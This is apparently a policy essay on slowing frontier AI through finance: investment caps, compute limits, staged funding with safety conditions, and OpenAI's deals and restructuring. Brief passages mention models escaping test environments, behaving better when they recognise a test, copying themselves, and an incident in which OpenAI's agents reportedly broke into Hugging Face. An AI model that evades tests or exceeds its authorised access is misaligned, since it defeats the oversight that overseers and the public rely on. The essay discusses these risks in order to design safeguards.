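The public record is too thin to show what effect the U.S. outbound investment rule has had. Treasury received roughly 100 notifications in the first 21 months, according to National Law Review's *Revised Outbound Investment Rule Extends Coverage to Biotech and 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). That is less than a fifth of what Treasury's upper estimate implied when it wrote the rule, which was up to 318 covered deals a year, or about 560 over 21 months.

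The gap is not clear evidence that the rule frightened investors away, because Treasury's estimate was deliberately high and included banned deals, which produce no notifications if investors obey the law. Some investors may also have failed to report, as Amidi did.

Funding totals would also be hard to interpret. Investors knew about the rule almost 17 months before it took effect, so some probably left early. US export controls on advanced chips also make Chinese developers less attractive to investors of any nationality.

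China also restricts foreign investment through a "negative list" of industries, including some internet services, in which foreign ownership is banned or capped. Chinese technology companies have long avoided these limits by selling foreigners shares in an offshore company that controls the Chinese business through contracts instead of ownership. A fall in American investment in China could therefore reflect Chinese policy, American policy, or investors' fear that either government will tighten its rules.

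A better test would compare Chinese developers just above the 10^25 threshold with those just below it, before and after January 2025. But few companies are near the threshold, and many don't publish their training compute. If the proposed ban takes effect, it will remove the threshold and make this comparison impossible.

Domestic investors can replace at least some American money. Earlier in 2026, DeepSeek planned to raise up to 50 billion yuan (about $7.35 billion), which would have been the largest round ever for a Chinese AI company. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, intended to supply up to 40% of that himself, or about $2.9 billion, according to The Decoder's *AI money keeps flowing as Deepseek plans record raise*, which cites The Information. By October, the company was close to a $12 billion round.

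DeepSeek is a poor test of the rule, however, because Liang's own hedge fund financed its growth and it had no large American backers to lose. A $12 billion round doesn't show that Chinese investors can match American ones either, since Anthropic raised more than five times as much in May. Replacing American cash also wouldn't necessarily replace the contacts, management help and prestige that American investors bring, which Treasury gave as a reason for restricting investment.

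### Designing a domestic cap

A US president probably couldn't use the outbound rule to cap investment in American companies. The rule originally rested on emergency powers for threats that come largely from abroad, so Congress would have to pass a new law for a domestic cap. The rule also restricts who may invest but doesn't cap the total a company raises, so permitted investors could together give a Chinese developer any amount.

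Existing law provides many of the tools needed for a domestic cap on investment in AI developers. Congress might, for example, want to limit each frontier developer to $50 billion of new outside money a year.

The law would have to define the companies it covers. A training-compute threshold would go out of date, as the outbound rule's did. Yearly spending on compute for research and training would be a better test, because a company couldn't avoid it by doing many medium-sized runs instead of one large one. The definition would also have to include every company the developer controls, whether through shares or contracts. The outbound rule has a useful test for holding companies, which it covers if more than half of their revenue, profit, capital spending or operating costs comes from covered businesses. Such a test wouldn't cover Alphabet as long as advertising and other businesses made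 up most of each of these figures.

Congress would then decide which money counts toward the cap. New shares, convertible notes and loans that give the lender a share of the profits should count, as they do under the outbound investment rule. So should computing capacity that a supplier provides free or at a discount in exchange for shares. A tender offer shouldn't count, because the company receives none of the money. Ordinary loans and the company's own revenue would remain obvious ways around the cap.

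The outbound rule can count convertible notes twice, at purchase and again at conversion, because Treasury wanted to see how often investors convert. A cap should count them only at purchase, since conversion usually brings in no new cash.

The limit should apply to any twelve-month period, not to each round or calendar year. It should count money when an investor makes a binding promise, because a developer can use that promise to order chips before the money arrives. If the investor never pays, the developer gets that part of its allowance back. Amazon's conditional $35 billion investment in OpenAI would use up most of a year's allowance on the day it was signed, even though OpenAI might wait years for the money.

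The cap could apply permanently or only after a trigger, such as a serious incident or a finding by outside evaluators that a developer's models can do most of its research. A trigger would leave companies unrestricted until there was evidence of danger, but they might rush to raise money if they saw the trigger coming. The twelve-month period would make this less useful, because a company that had raised $50 billion in the six months before the trigger would already have reached the cap. Congress would remove this protection if it copied the outbound rule's exemption for earlier commitments.

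Treasury or the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US share sales, could enforce the cap. Either would have to approve large deals before they closed, because a company can't easily return money it has spent on chips. A fine of twice the deal's value could deter a small investor, but on a $65 billion round it would be $130 billion, which nobody would expect the government to collect. Cancelling the excess shares and returning the money is a more believable threat. Enforcement needn't cost much compared with deals of this size. Congress authorised $150 million to implement the new outbound investment rules, according to Mayer Brown's *2026 NDAA Updates To Outbound Investment Rule* (2026).

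Finally, the law should specify what ends the restriction. Officials could lift it when independent evaluators found that a developer's safeguards matched its models' capabilities. An expiry date would also help prevent the cap from lasting longer than needed. *COINS Act* (2026) notes that the outbound investment statute lapses seven years after enactment unless Congress renews it. For AI, one year would be more reasonable, since few people would have predicted seven years ago how much money developers now raise.

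### How companies would get round a careless cap

A carelessly written law might only bar any frontier developer from selling more than $50 billion of shares at once. The table shows how a company could still raise $150 billion.

| Method | What the company does | What the law would have to change |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting the round | Sells $50 billion of shares three times, a week apart | Add up all money over any twelve months |
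| Using affiliates | Raises $50 billion each through the parent, a data centre company and a research company | Apply one limit to the whole group |
| Issuing convertible notes | Sells $50 billion of shares and $100 billion of notes that become shares next year | Count the notes when investors buy them |

A calendar-year limit would be only a little better than a limit per round, because the company could raise $50 billion on 31 December and another $50 billion the next day.

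Affiliates would probably cause the most trouble. The data centre company in the table could buy chips with its $50 billion and rent them to the parent at cost. The parent would get the compute without any of the money entering its accounts. If outside investors owned 60% of the data centre company, a test based on majority ownership would not cover it. Regulators would have to establish who decides how the company uses its chips, which is harder than establishing who owns its shares. The outbound rule bans any action meant to evade it, which would help, but officials would have to prove intent.

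Anthropic's rounds show how much these details matter. A limit of $50 billion per round would not have affected its $30 billion round of February 2026, but would have cut its May round from $65 billion to $50 billion. The same limit applied over twelve months would have allowed only $7 billion in May, because Anthropic had also raised $13 billion the previous September. By November, when Anthropic went public, the September round would no longer have counted, and the company could have raised another $13 billion. If the law also copied the outbound rule's exemption for listed shares, the company could have sold any number of additional shares once trading began.

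### Proposals to limit compute

Most detailed plans for slowing AI would limit compute. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) want governments to build the ability to halt frontier development worldwide, and much of their research agenda concerns chips. One of their open questions is what means exist "other than compute and security" to control AI. Even people who want to stop frontier AI altogether have therefore done little work on finance.

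One published proposal would cap the total compute each company may use for internal research and development, to guard against dangers that may appear suddenly, such as AI systems that pursue their own goals. Below the cap, companies would pay a tax whose rate rises with each further block of compute, to address harms that grow more gradually. A separate limit on single training runs would make evasion harder, and a separate tax on the use of very capable models would slow the loss of jobs. Capping total research compute makes more sense than capping training runs alone if final runs use only about a tenth of research compute, as an estimate for OpenAI suggests.

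AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* offers four options for the US government:

- Companies temporarily stop improving frontier models, for example by using all of their compute to serve outside customers.
- Companies use at least 70% of their compute for outside customers and 25% for safety research whose results and code they publish, which leaves 5% for improving capabilities.
- Companies use only models that finished training at least nine months earlier to help with AI research.
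- Independent assessors estimate the risk from each company, and the government sets a maximum, such as a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month.

None of the four measures restricts money, and the first two are designed to let companies keep earning it. Requiring companies to publish their safety research also avoids relying on auditors to distinguish it from capabilities research, which they would struggle to do. A company has less reason to disguise capabilities research as safety work if its competitors can read the results.

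If a developer may use only a fixed share of its compute for research, its research compute can still grow as fast as its total. With a 5% share and a total that grows by a factor of 3.5 a year, the permitted research compute after three years would be about twice as large as all the compute the developer had at the start. AI Futures Project would have the government adjust the shares as it measures capabilities, which might deal with this, but the government would have to keep tightening them against companies that were becoming richer. Limiting outside money could partly correct the problem by slowing the growth of the total.

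### Borrowing from bank supervision

Bank supervisors have long overseen companies whose failure can harm everyone else. After the 2008 financial crisis, they agreed on international standards called Basel III, which require a bank with riskier assets to have more shareholders' money to absorb losses. Supervisors can raise the requirement during a lending boom and relax it afterwards.

Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, adapts this system to the models that AI companies use internally. He measures how much harm a misaligned model might do with a formula:

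effective compute at risk = training compute × autonomy × reach

Autonomy and reach are ratings from 0 to 1, relative to the most autonomous and most widely connected systems in the industry. For example, a model with an effective training compute of 10^26 operations, an autonomy of 0.8 and a reach of 0.5 has a score of 10^26 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 4 × 10^25. If the company cuts the model off from most other systems and its reach falls to 0.05, the score falls to a tenth. A high score, or poor results in safety tests, would require stronger network isolation, more independent audits or slower deployment. These requirements would tighten across the industry when capabilities rose unusually fast, as they do for banks in a boom.

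Mehta's "buffers" are therefore safety controls, not sums of money, and he proposes a voluntary pilot. His formula also shows why funding is a very indirect measure of danger. Two companies could raise the same amount and train equally large models, yet one might score ten times higher because it connected its model to far more outside systems.

Copying the bank rules exactly would have the opposite effect from a funding cap. A bank that wants to take more risk must raise more money from shareholders, so an AI developer under the same rule would have a reason to hold larger funding rounds. A reserve requirement, which Mehta doesn't suggest, would be closer to financial restraint because it would slow spending without stopping any investor from buying shares. If a developer had to keep 30% of each round in an account that it could use only to pay for accidents, a $65 billion round would leave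 $45.5 billion to spend.

### Would a tax on investment work?

None of these plans taxes or freezes investment itself; the proposed taxes fall on computing or on the use of models. A tax on new investment would be simple to collect, but at current valuations it might do little to slow AI development. If the government had taken 20% of the money in Anthropic's May round, the company would have had to raise $81.25 billion to keep $65 billion. If investors still valued Anthropic at $965 billion, including the $65 billion it kept, they would have wanted about 8.4% of the company instead of 6.7%. Anthropic could have bought just as much compute, and its existing owners would have given up less than two percentage points more of the company.

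The same tax would hurt a developer worth $100 billion after the round far more, because investors would want 81% of the company instead of 65%. A tax on investment would therefore fall most heavily on developers with low valuations, which are not necessarily the most dangerous. A tax on research compute wouldn't depend on valuations, although the richest companies could still choose to pay it.

### A cap on money compared with a cap on compute

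| | Cap on money raised | Cap on research compute |
|---|---|---|
| What it restricts | Everything the money would have paid for, including safety work and customer service | Experiments and training |
| What officials check | Share registers, contracts and bank transfers | What each group of chips is doing |
| Main ways round it | Revenue, ordinary loans, a rich parent company | Disguised research, work passed to outside firms |
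| How soon it works | After the company has used up its cash and existing contracts | As soon as the company cancels experiments |
| Who feels it most | Independent developers that rely on investors | Every developer that does large-scale research |

A compute cap is more precise than a money cap because it can limit a company's research while leaving it free to serve customers. Under a money cap, a company in a race might cut safety research before it cut training. Treasury's complaint about thresholds is that training compute no longer identifies the most advanced models. This is less of a problem for a cap on total research compute, which doesn't have to identify those models because it limits how much research a company can do on any model.

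Investment is much easier to check than the use of computing. AI Futures Project wants auditors with the same access as privileged employees to confirm that computing reported as serving outside customers actually serves them. Even then, a company could pay an outside firm to generate training data with the company's own model and then buy the data back, so the plan includes a ban on buying AI-generated data. A few lawyers and accountants can check a funding round. OpenAI and Anthropic held only eight main rounds between them in 2025 and 2026, and the parties documented each one in contracts that they expected to defend in court.

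The best argument for limiting investment in AI developers is that the limits would be relatively easy to enforce. Funding rounds are few and too big to hide, and investors have their own reasons to demand accurate records. A government could also act before a company buys chips or builds anything, whereas a compute cap leaves expensive machines doing less research than planned. If officials had to impose a limit within weeks and had no auditors inside the companies, they could at least stop the next funding round.

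But a spending cap is a poor way to limit danger, because it treats a billion dollars spent on answering customers' questions the same as a billion spent on automating AI research, although their risks are very different. The cap would also weaken each year as methods improved. If methods improved threefold each year, the lowest estimate in *The Closing Window*, $50 billion of compute two years from now would achieve what $450 billion would achieve today. To keep attainable capability constant, Congress would have to cut the cap by two-thirds every year. It would need to cut faster if chips also became cheaper, though a cap that slowed research would slow the improvement in methods somewhat.

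The power to decide who may raise money is also easy to abuse. AI Futures Project favors compute limits partly because they would apply equally to all frontier companies, which makes it hard for a government to punish one it dislikes. Under a funding cap with case-by-case exemptions, like the national interest exemption in the outbound rule, a president could approve a friendly company's round and delay its rival's.

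These objections are strong arguments against using a cap as the main way to slow AI, but much weaker ones against a duty to report. The outbound rule already requires investors to describe notifiable deals to the government, which takes an estimated 50 to 90 hours of work per deal. An equivalent report for a domestic developer could list each large investment and the compute commitments that depend on it. If the company had to file the report 30 days before the deal closed, regulators would learn about a major expansion before training began on the new chips, and could then decide whether to limit the compute.

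## Paying in stages when conditions are met

Investors can delay a developer's money without a new law by writing a contract that attaches conditions to each tranche. Venture investors have long done this to limit their losses on companies that fail. They could use the same kind of contract to withhold money until after a safety test, but the conditions that OpenAI's biggest investors have disclosed require other things, such as restructuring the company or listing its shares.

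### Why investors pay in stages

Founders usually know more about their company than its investors do, and they may want to keep a project going when the investors would rather close it. Investors who pay everything at the start have little power to stop them. Paying in stages lets investors look at the results before deciding whether to pay the rest.

Gompers (1995) studied a random sample of 794 venture-backed companies in *Optimal Investment, Monitoring, and the Staging of Venture Capital*. He expected investors to check most often on companies whose managers could most easily waste money unnoticed, and the data supported this. Investors checked more often in industries where companies had few buildings, machines or other tangible assets that could be sold after a failure, spent heavily on research, or had high market values compared with the assets in their accounts. Gompers concluded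 that investors gather information periodically and keep the option to abandon projects that have little chance of going public.

*The causes and consequences of venture capital stage financing* (Tian, 2011), a later study, used distance to test how monitoring affects staging, since distant companies are harder to monitor. It found that investors farther from a company tended to use more funding rounds, leave less time between them and put less money into each. Kaplan and Stromberg (2002) found a similar pattern in venture contracts, which set more conditions for the entrepreneur when the risks inside the company were greater.

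All three studies cover ordinary start-ups, where the main danger is that investors lose their money. Even so, the results suggest that investors who can't judge what happens inside an AI laboratory should prefer small, frequent payments. That preference would be weaker if the company owned data centres, because investors could sell the chips if it failed.

Staging also has drawbacks. *Ethnic Ties in US Venture Capital Stage Financing* lists the expense of negotiating each round, the economies of scale lost when money arrives in parts, short-term behaviour by entrepreneurs, and too little investment in young companies. Losing economies of scale could matter a lot to an AI developer, since half a data centre may be of little use. Short-term behaviour is the bigger worry for safety, because if the next payment depends on a product launch in six months, managers have a reason to postpone safety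 research that will take two years.

### When staging makes a risky project worth funding

Suppose a developer needs $10 billion for a project that has a 20% chance of being worth $40 billion and will otherwise be worth nothing. Investors who pay up front lose $2 billion on average:

0.2 × $40bn − $10bn = −$2bn

Now suppose the first $2 billion pays for a trial that reveals the outcome before the other $8 billion is due. Four times out of five, the investors learn that the project has failed and lose only the $2 billion. Otherwise they pay the remaining $8 billion and get something worth $40 billion. On average they gain $4.4 billion:

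0.2 × ($40bn − $8bn) − $2bn = $4.4bn

Investors would need a 25% chance of success to break even if they paid up front, but only 6.25% with the trial. Staging can therefore bring money to projects that nobody would otherwise fund.

Paying in stages is a poor way to slow AI development unless the conditions concern safety. Commercial conditions cut off funding for projects that don't work, which were not going to advance AI much anyway. A company whose very capable model sometimes ignores instructions could meet every sales target and receive all its money on time.

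Investors could often afford to add a safety condition. If only half of the successful projects also passed a safety test, and investors got nothing from the others, their average gain would fall to $1.2 billion. They would break even if about 31% passed. Investors would lose less if the developer could fix the problems instead. Delaying every successful project by a year would reduce the average gain to about $3.1 billion for investors who require a 25% annual return.

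### What OpenAI's investors rewarded

SoftBank's $40 billion deal with OpenAI in March 2025 had the clearest condition. According to SoftBank's *Announcement Regarding Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2025), SoftBank and its co-investors would pay $10 billion in April and up to $30 billion in December. The second payment would fall to $10 billion unless OpenAI changed the rules for sharing profits among its owners by the end of the year, or in some circumstances by early 2026.

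The condition rewarded OpenAI for becoming a company with more conventional shares. As SoftBank intended, OpenAI restructured in October, and SoftBank paid the final $22.5 billion on 26 December, according to SoftBank's *Completion of Additional $22.5 Billion Investment in OpenAI* (2025).

In September 2025, Nvidia announced a letter of intent to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI as OpenAI deployed at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems (NVIDIA, 2025). That came to about $10 billion per gigawatt, according to Constellation Research's *Nvidia to invest $100 billion in OpenAI*. The faster OpenAI built data centres, the sooner it would have received the money. Nvidia also had much to gain from speed, because analysts thought the deal could bring it as much as $500 billion in revenue.

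Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, told investors in December 2025 that Nvidia and OpenAI hadn't signed a final agreement (Fortune, 2025). In February 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told reporters that the $100 billion "was never a commitment" and that Nvidia would invest "one step at a time" (Fortune, 2026). Nvidia then joined OpenAI's 2026 round with $30 billion. The planned payments per gigawatt show what a supplier would like to reward, but they never bound either company.

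Amazon's contract did bind both sides. Amazon's *Form 8-K* (2026), a notice to US securities regulators, includes most of the contract for the $35 billion it was to invest in OpenAI after its first $15 billion. Amazon could buy the shares at any time, but it had to buy all of them if OpenAI listed its shares in the United States or reached a milestone that Amazon redacted from the public version. The obligation would expire at the end of 2028, or earlier if the companies' separate agreement to develop products together ended.

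Muppidi, Gardizy and Holmes reported before the signing, in *Amazon’s $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI Could Hinge on IPO, AGI*, that the milestone might be artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that matches human abilities. OpenAI's Sam Altman later said the company was "not doing new deals that stop when AGI gets reached", which GeekWire took as a sign that Amazon's deal had no such clause. But Altman was talking about deals that end at AGI, so his statement doesn't rule out a payment triggered by it. If the report was right, the contract offered OpenAI money sooner for building more powerful AI, giving it a reason to speed up development.

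Amazon paid everything within about five months. It invested $13.7 billion between April and June and the last $21.3 billion in July, although OpenAI had not gone public and Amazon gave no reason, according to PYMNTS's *Amazon Completes $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI*. The $13.7 billion was probably voluntary, because meeting the milestone would have obliged Amazon to buy all the remaining shares. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the same month as the final payment. The contract appears to excuse Amazon from paying during certain "specified events", but their definition is also blacked out, so outsiders can't tell whether a safety incident would count.

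SoftBank scheduled its own $30 billion in the 2026 round mostly by date. It paid the second $10 billion on 1 July and planned to pay the third on 1 October, or sooner if OpenAI listed its shares, according to SoftBank's *Execution of Follow-on Investment (Second Tranche) in OpenAI* (2026). Fixed dates spread out the investor's payments but give the developer no reason to change its behavior.

### How two states used OpenAI's deadline

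The best example of funding terms leading to safety commitments involves two state attorneys general, who invested no money. SoftBank's funding depended on OpenAI's restructuring, which the attorneys general of Delaware and California could challenge. They had this power because state attorneys general in the United States protect the public's interest in charitable assets, and OpenAI began as a Delaware nonprofit with its headquarters in California.

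OpenAI's first restructuring plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, reviewed OpenAI's proposals for more than a year and announced on 28 October 2025 that she would not object to the revised version, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had settled his terms with OpenAI a day earlier in a *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). The business became a public benefit corporation, whose directors must consider a stated public purpose as well as profit, and the nonprofit kept control of it.

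The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) describes the main safety terms in Delaware's statement. The nonprofit's board keeps a Safety and Security Committee that can review OpenAI's technology development and stop the release of a new product. The nonprofit can appoint and remove the corporation's directors, and within a year its own board had to include at least two people who didn't sit on the corporation's board. Jennings also checked that the nonprofit was treated fairly in the restructuring, according to Cozen O'Connor's *CA and DE AGs Secure Safety and Oversight Commitments*.

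SoftBank's deadline probably strengthened the attorneys general's position. If OpenAI hadn't restructured by then, the second payment would have shrunk by $20 billion. An attorney general therefore needed only a fair chance of keeping a lawsuit going past the deadline, even without a strong chance of winning it. A lawsuit with a 25% chance of lasting that long would have cost OpenAI $5 billion on average, before legal fees, which is far more than a safety committee would cost. The attorneys general would have lost no money by waiting.

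OpenAI gave California formal notice of the final plan on 10 and 13 October, less than three months before SoftBank's year-end deadline. Later that month, SoftBank's board approved the remaining $22.5 billion on condition that the restructuring went ahead, according to a report that Reuters (2025) could not verify. The timing and the sums suggest that the deadline helped, but they don't prove that OpenAI would have refused the same terms without it. SoftBank could also have extended the deadline, and OpenAI could have looked for other investors.

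This bargaining power comes from the threat of delay, which is mostly gone once an attorney general has agreed not to object and the investor has paid. Officials should therefore ask for lasting powers, such as the right to stop a release, rather than promises of good behaviour. These powers only matter if somebody uses them. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control of OpenAI "illusory" because he saw no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business.

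The agreements also didn't limit how much OpenAI could raise or how quickly it could train new models, and they removed an obstacle to SoftBank's payment. The attorneys general approved a large investment in exchange for more control over what OpenAI could release. Whether that slowed AI development depends on how strict the committee is.

A legislature could create a similar opportunity in every large round. Amazon's contract didn't require it to buy shares if a law or court order prohibited the purchase, or if certain regulatory approvals were missing. If large share sales legally required a safety approval, terms like these would hold the money back even if the investor didn't care about safety.

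### Designing a safety tranche

A safety tranche would release part of an investment only after the developer met a safety condition. Suppose a developer raises $30 billion at a post-money valuation of $1 trillion. It receives $10 billion at signing, and the other $20 billion depends on the terms in the table.

| Question | Possible term |
|---|---|
| What releases the money? | No escape from a test environment in 3,000 new tests of the developer's most capable model, and no unresolved serious incident |
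| Who decides? | An outside evaluator with full access to the model and the developer's incident records |
| Who may waive the condition? | Nobody without the consent of a named public body |
| Where is the money meanwhile? | In an escrow account, which an independent agent controls |
| Can the developer raise money elsewhere? | Not until it passes, except on the same condition |
| What if it never passes? | The money goes back to the investors after 18 months |

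The trigger has to be specific enough that both sides can tell whether the developer has met it. "Acceptable safety" would lead to an argument every time. A count of escapes is much clearer, and the number of tests follows from simple statistics. A model that escapes once in every 1,000 attempts has about a 5% chance of getting through 3,000 tests without an escape:

0.999^3000 ≈ 0.05

The calculation assumes that the tests are independent and that the model behaves the same way in tests as in ordinary use, but a model that recognises a test might behave better than usual. The standard is also weak for a system that runs millions of times. A model that escapes once in 100,000 attempts would almost certainly pass, but would escape about ten times in a million runs. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million would take about 3 million tests.

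The developer shouldn't know the tests in advance, or it could train the model to pass them without making the model safer in other situations. The condition about serious incidents covers some of what the tests miss, but it also gives the developer a reason to hide incidents. The evaluator therefore needs access to the original records, and the contract needs to penalize concealment.

The evaluator also tests a different model from the one the money will pay for. Today's model may pass easily while its successor, trained with ten times the compute, is dangerous. Smaller tranches, each covering perhaps a threefold increase in training compute, would help by giving the evaluator another chance to stop the money before the next increase.

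Amazon's contract required OpenAI's chief executive or finance chief to certify before each purchase that the company had kept its promises. That may be reasonable for facts about accounts and share ownership, where a false certificate could bring a lawsuit. But an executive seeking $20 billion for the company shouldn't decide whether a model is safe. Nor should the investor, which expects to profit from the developer's growth. Whoever evaluates the model should receive the same fee whatever the result, and neither party should be able to dismiss the evaluator without the other's consent. The embedded evaluators that Amodei proposes could do the job if the developer didn't control their employment.

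The rules on waiver matter even more. Amazon could waive OpenAI's conditions or buy the shares early, and the two companies could agree to amend the contract, which barred anyone else from enforcing it. These terms are sensible when a condition protects only the investor, but a safety condition protects people who never signed the contract, and both companies may want to drop it just when it becomes expensive. A public body would need the right to refuse a waiver and to go to court if the companies ignored its refusal. It might, for example, allow an early payment for an urgent security repair but not for more training.

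### Where the money waits

If the investor kept the $20 billion, it might not have the money when the developer met the conditions. SoftBank borrowed the $10 billion it paid OpenAI in July 2026, and a lender may be less generous a year later. If the developer held the money, it might be tempted to spend it, and creditors could claim it if the developer went bankrupt. An escrow account avoids most of these problems, as long as the developer can't borrow against it.

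At an interest rate of 4%, $20 billion in escrow earns $800 million a year. Investors who require a 15% return would want $3 billion, so each year of waiting would cost them $2.2 billion. They would probably ask for a lower share price in return, which would shift some of the cost to the developer's existing owners.

Fixing the share price in advance could also weaken the developer's incentive to pass the test. If investors agree to buy at a $1 trillion valuation, their $20 billion buys 2% of the company. If the company doubles in value while the money is in escrow, a new investor would accept about 1% for the same amount, so the developer might no longer want the tranche. Setting the price when the money leaves escrow would avoid this problem, but investors would lose the chance to buy at the old price.

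If the developer had already ordered $20 billion of chips expecting to pass, failing could bankrupt it, and the evaluator would be under great pressure to approve the payment. So the contract should forbid compute commitments that depend on a tranche the developer hasn't earned.

### When another investor offers money without conditions

None of these terms matters if the developer can raise the same $20 billion elsewhere without them. Suppose the developer is worth $1 trillion and expects the safety condition to cost it $5 billion through delays. It would be equally well off selling 2% of itself to the cautious investor for $20 billion or 2.5% to a rival investor for the same amount with no condition, because the extra 0.5% is worth $5 billion. The rival would then get its shares at a 20% discount because it didn't require the safety condition.

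A ban on other fundraising solves this only after the developer has signed, so the developer could still choose the rival investor before then. The developer might accept the condition anyway if the cautious investor brought something scarce, such as chips, or offered a better price. Otherwise, most large investors would have to insist on similar terms, or the law would have to require them.

A condition set by one investor might achieve little. In OpenAI's 2026 round, Amazon's later payment of $35 billion was 29% of the $122 billion total. If Amazon had made that payment depend on a safety test, OpenAI would still have had $87 billion in promises from Amazon's first payment and the other investors. A condition on the whole round would have been much harder to ignore, though customers' payments would still have kept the company running.

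### Could the payments be automatic?

One published proposal would replace much of this contract with software. It would hold funding for AI laboratories in escrow until they proved that their use of computing power matched their declarations. Each chip would have an identification number and sensors that measured its power use. The laboratory would supply a zero-knowledge proof, which uses cryptography to show that a statement is true without revealing the underlying data. A separate, protected computer would monitor the model for forbidden actions such as copying itself. If the checks failed, a network would stop the funding within milliseconds.

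The proposal sensibly keeps the money in escrow, where a laboratory can't spend it. Automatic rules would make it harder for a friendly investor to waive a condition privately. But a broken sensor could stop a payment just as a real violation would, and the proposal doesn't specify who would hear an appeal.

Its triggers are only partly adequate. Comparing the declared and real numbers of chips would reveal a hidden data centre, but a developer can still train a dangerous model in a fully declared one. Watching for forbidden actions comes closer to measuring danger, but somebody has to list those actions, and a new model may do harm in ways that nobody thought to include.

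Software doesn't remove the need for an independent certifier either. People would have to choose the rules, inspect the sensors and check that nobody had tampered with the protected computer. If Nvidia, which invests in OpenAI and sells to it, supplied the chips and their sensors, it would be helping to decide whether OpenAI got its money. The technology is also at an early stage, according to the proposal itself.

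Cutting off funding quickly would achieve very little, because investors pay in instalments months apart, and missing one wouldn't stop a training run that the developer could already pay for. If a model is copying itself across the internet, shutting down its chips within milliseconds would be useful, but freezing the escrow account that fast wouldn't help.

The proposal also has no way to stop a rival funder from offering unconditional money. It relies on incentives for developers to join, including cheaper insurance and faster access to larger tranches. Those might persuade some developers to accept the checks, but a developer that passed them would get more money sooner than it does now.

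## How valuations push and restrain developers

The price investors pay for a developer's shares can affect how fast the developer works, even when the investment contract sets no conditions. A high price makes capital cheap, but it also leaves managers with growth targets they may be able to meet only by releasing better models quickly. A lower price relieves some of that pressure, but the price has to fall very far before the company can't raise the money it needs.

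### The growth behind a price

In autumn 2026, OpenAI was selling shares at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. That was about 36 times the $35 billion in revenue it forecast for the year, a figure given in TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI lowers funding target to $20 billion amid doubts over valuation*. If investors require a 20% annual return and expect the company to be valued at ten times its yearly revenue in five years, OpenAI would by then have to be worth about $3.1 trillion, ignoring later dilution, and have yearly revenue of $311 billion. Its revenue would have to grow by 55% a year to reach that level. At half the initial valuation, growth of 35% a year would be enough.

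Some ways of raising revenue have little to do with dangerous capabilities. In 2026 OpenAI introduced advertising in ChatGPT, which Sam Altman had once called a "last resort", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI valued at $1 trillion after record $157 billion funding round*. But its sales also depend on new models. Sales rose after it released GPT-6 in September and then stalled, partly because GPT-6.2 got a mixed reception, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *OpenAI* (2026). At the end of November, annualised revenue was about $50 billion, almost the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below the company's internal forecast for the quarter. OpenAI responded by promoting its coding and productivity tools harder to businesses and preparing more specialised models. Stalled sales give a company a commercial reason to release models more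 often, which could leave less time for safety testing.

Each successful round also makes the next one harder. The Paypers' *OpenAI reportedly in talks for USD 30 bln raise ahead of IPO* (2026) points out that a higher private valuation raises the threshold for a stock market listing, because public investors would be expected to pay at least as much.

### When the next round is cheaper

Investors call a sale of shares at a lower price than the last one a down round. It can trigger protections for earlier investors, who usually hold preferred shares that convert into ordinary ones. If the company later sells shares more cheaply, each preferred share may convert into more than one ordinary share. The most common version uses a weighted average:

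new conversion price = old price × (A + B) / (A + C)

A is the number of shares before the new round, B is the number the new investors would have bought with the same money at the old price, and C is the number they actually buy. A harsher version, the full ratchet, lowers the conversion price to the new share price.

Suppose a developer has 100 million shares. Founders and staff own 90 million, and an investor paid $1 billion for the other 10 million, or $100 each. The developer now raises another $1 billion at $50 a share, so it issues 20 million new shares.

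| First investor's protection | First investor owns | New investor owns | Founders and staff own |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.3% | 16.7% | 75.0% |
| Weighted average | 9.0% | 16.5% | 74.4% |
| Full ratchet | 15.4% | 15.4% | 69.2% |

At the old price, founders and staff would have kept 81.8%. Even without a protection clause, the lower price reduces their stake by almost seven percentage points, and a full ratchet nearly doubles that loss. Under a related clause, the payments company Square promised some late investors a 20% gain when it went public. Square listed in 2015 at $9 a share, below the $15.46 they had paid, and had to give them extra shares worth about $93 million.

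A down round also cuts staff pay. If the share price falls from $100 to $50, an option to buy a share at $100 has no immediate value. Restricted stock, which staff receive outright once they have worked at the company long enough, loses half its value. To keep an engineer's yearly pay constant, the company must then grant twice as many shares, which dilutes other shareholders.

Founders and senior staff have a lot to lose from a down round, in which a company raises money at a lower valuation than before, and they also decide when to release models. If revenue falls behind the forecast, they may choose to launch a model early rather than accept a down round.

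### The share sale behind OpenAI's 2023 crisis

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. The dismissal put in doubt a tender offer the company was arranging, led by the venture firm Thrive Capital, that would let employees sell shares at a valuation of about $86 billion. That was roughly three times the valuation in a share sale earlier in the year.

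Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the board resigned. Altman returned as chief executive five days after his dismissal, with a mostly new board, and the tender offer later went ahead.

The share sale's influence on the staff is hard to judge. Their letter criticised the board's competence and conduct but didn't mention the sale. Helen Toner, one of the directors who removed Altman, said on a podcast in 2024 that some employees had been about to make a lot of money from the sale. She also thought employees cared about their colleagues and their work, and feared the company would collapse. Microsoft had offered to match their pay, so some may have expected to recover their losses there.

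The law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed the dismissal for OpenAI, attributed the board's decision to a loss of trust in Altman and not to concerns about safety or the pace of development. But a board that did want to stop a training run could meet the same resistance, since anything that threatens the company's value also threatens its employees' savings. It would probably meet less resistance just after a tender offer than just before one.

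### How far would the price have to fall?

A company that raises $30 billion at a pre-money valuation of $1.4 trillion, roughly what OpenAI first sought in autumn 2026, has to sell 2.1% of itself. If the valuation halves to $700 billion, it has to sell 4.1%.

| Pre-money valuation | Share of the company sold for $30bn | What remains of an existing 10% stake |
|---|---|---|
| $1.4tn | 2.1% | 9.8% |
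| $700bn | 4.1% | 9.6% |
| $280bn | 9.7% | 9.0% |
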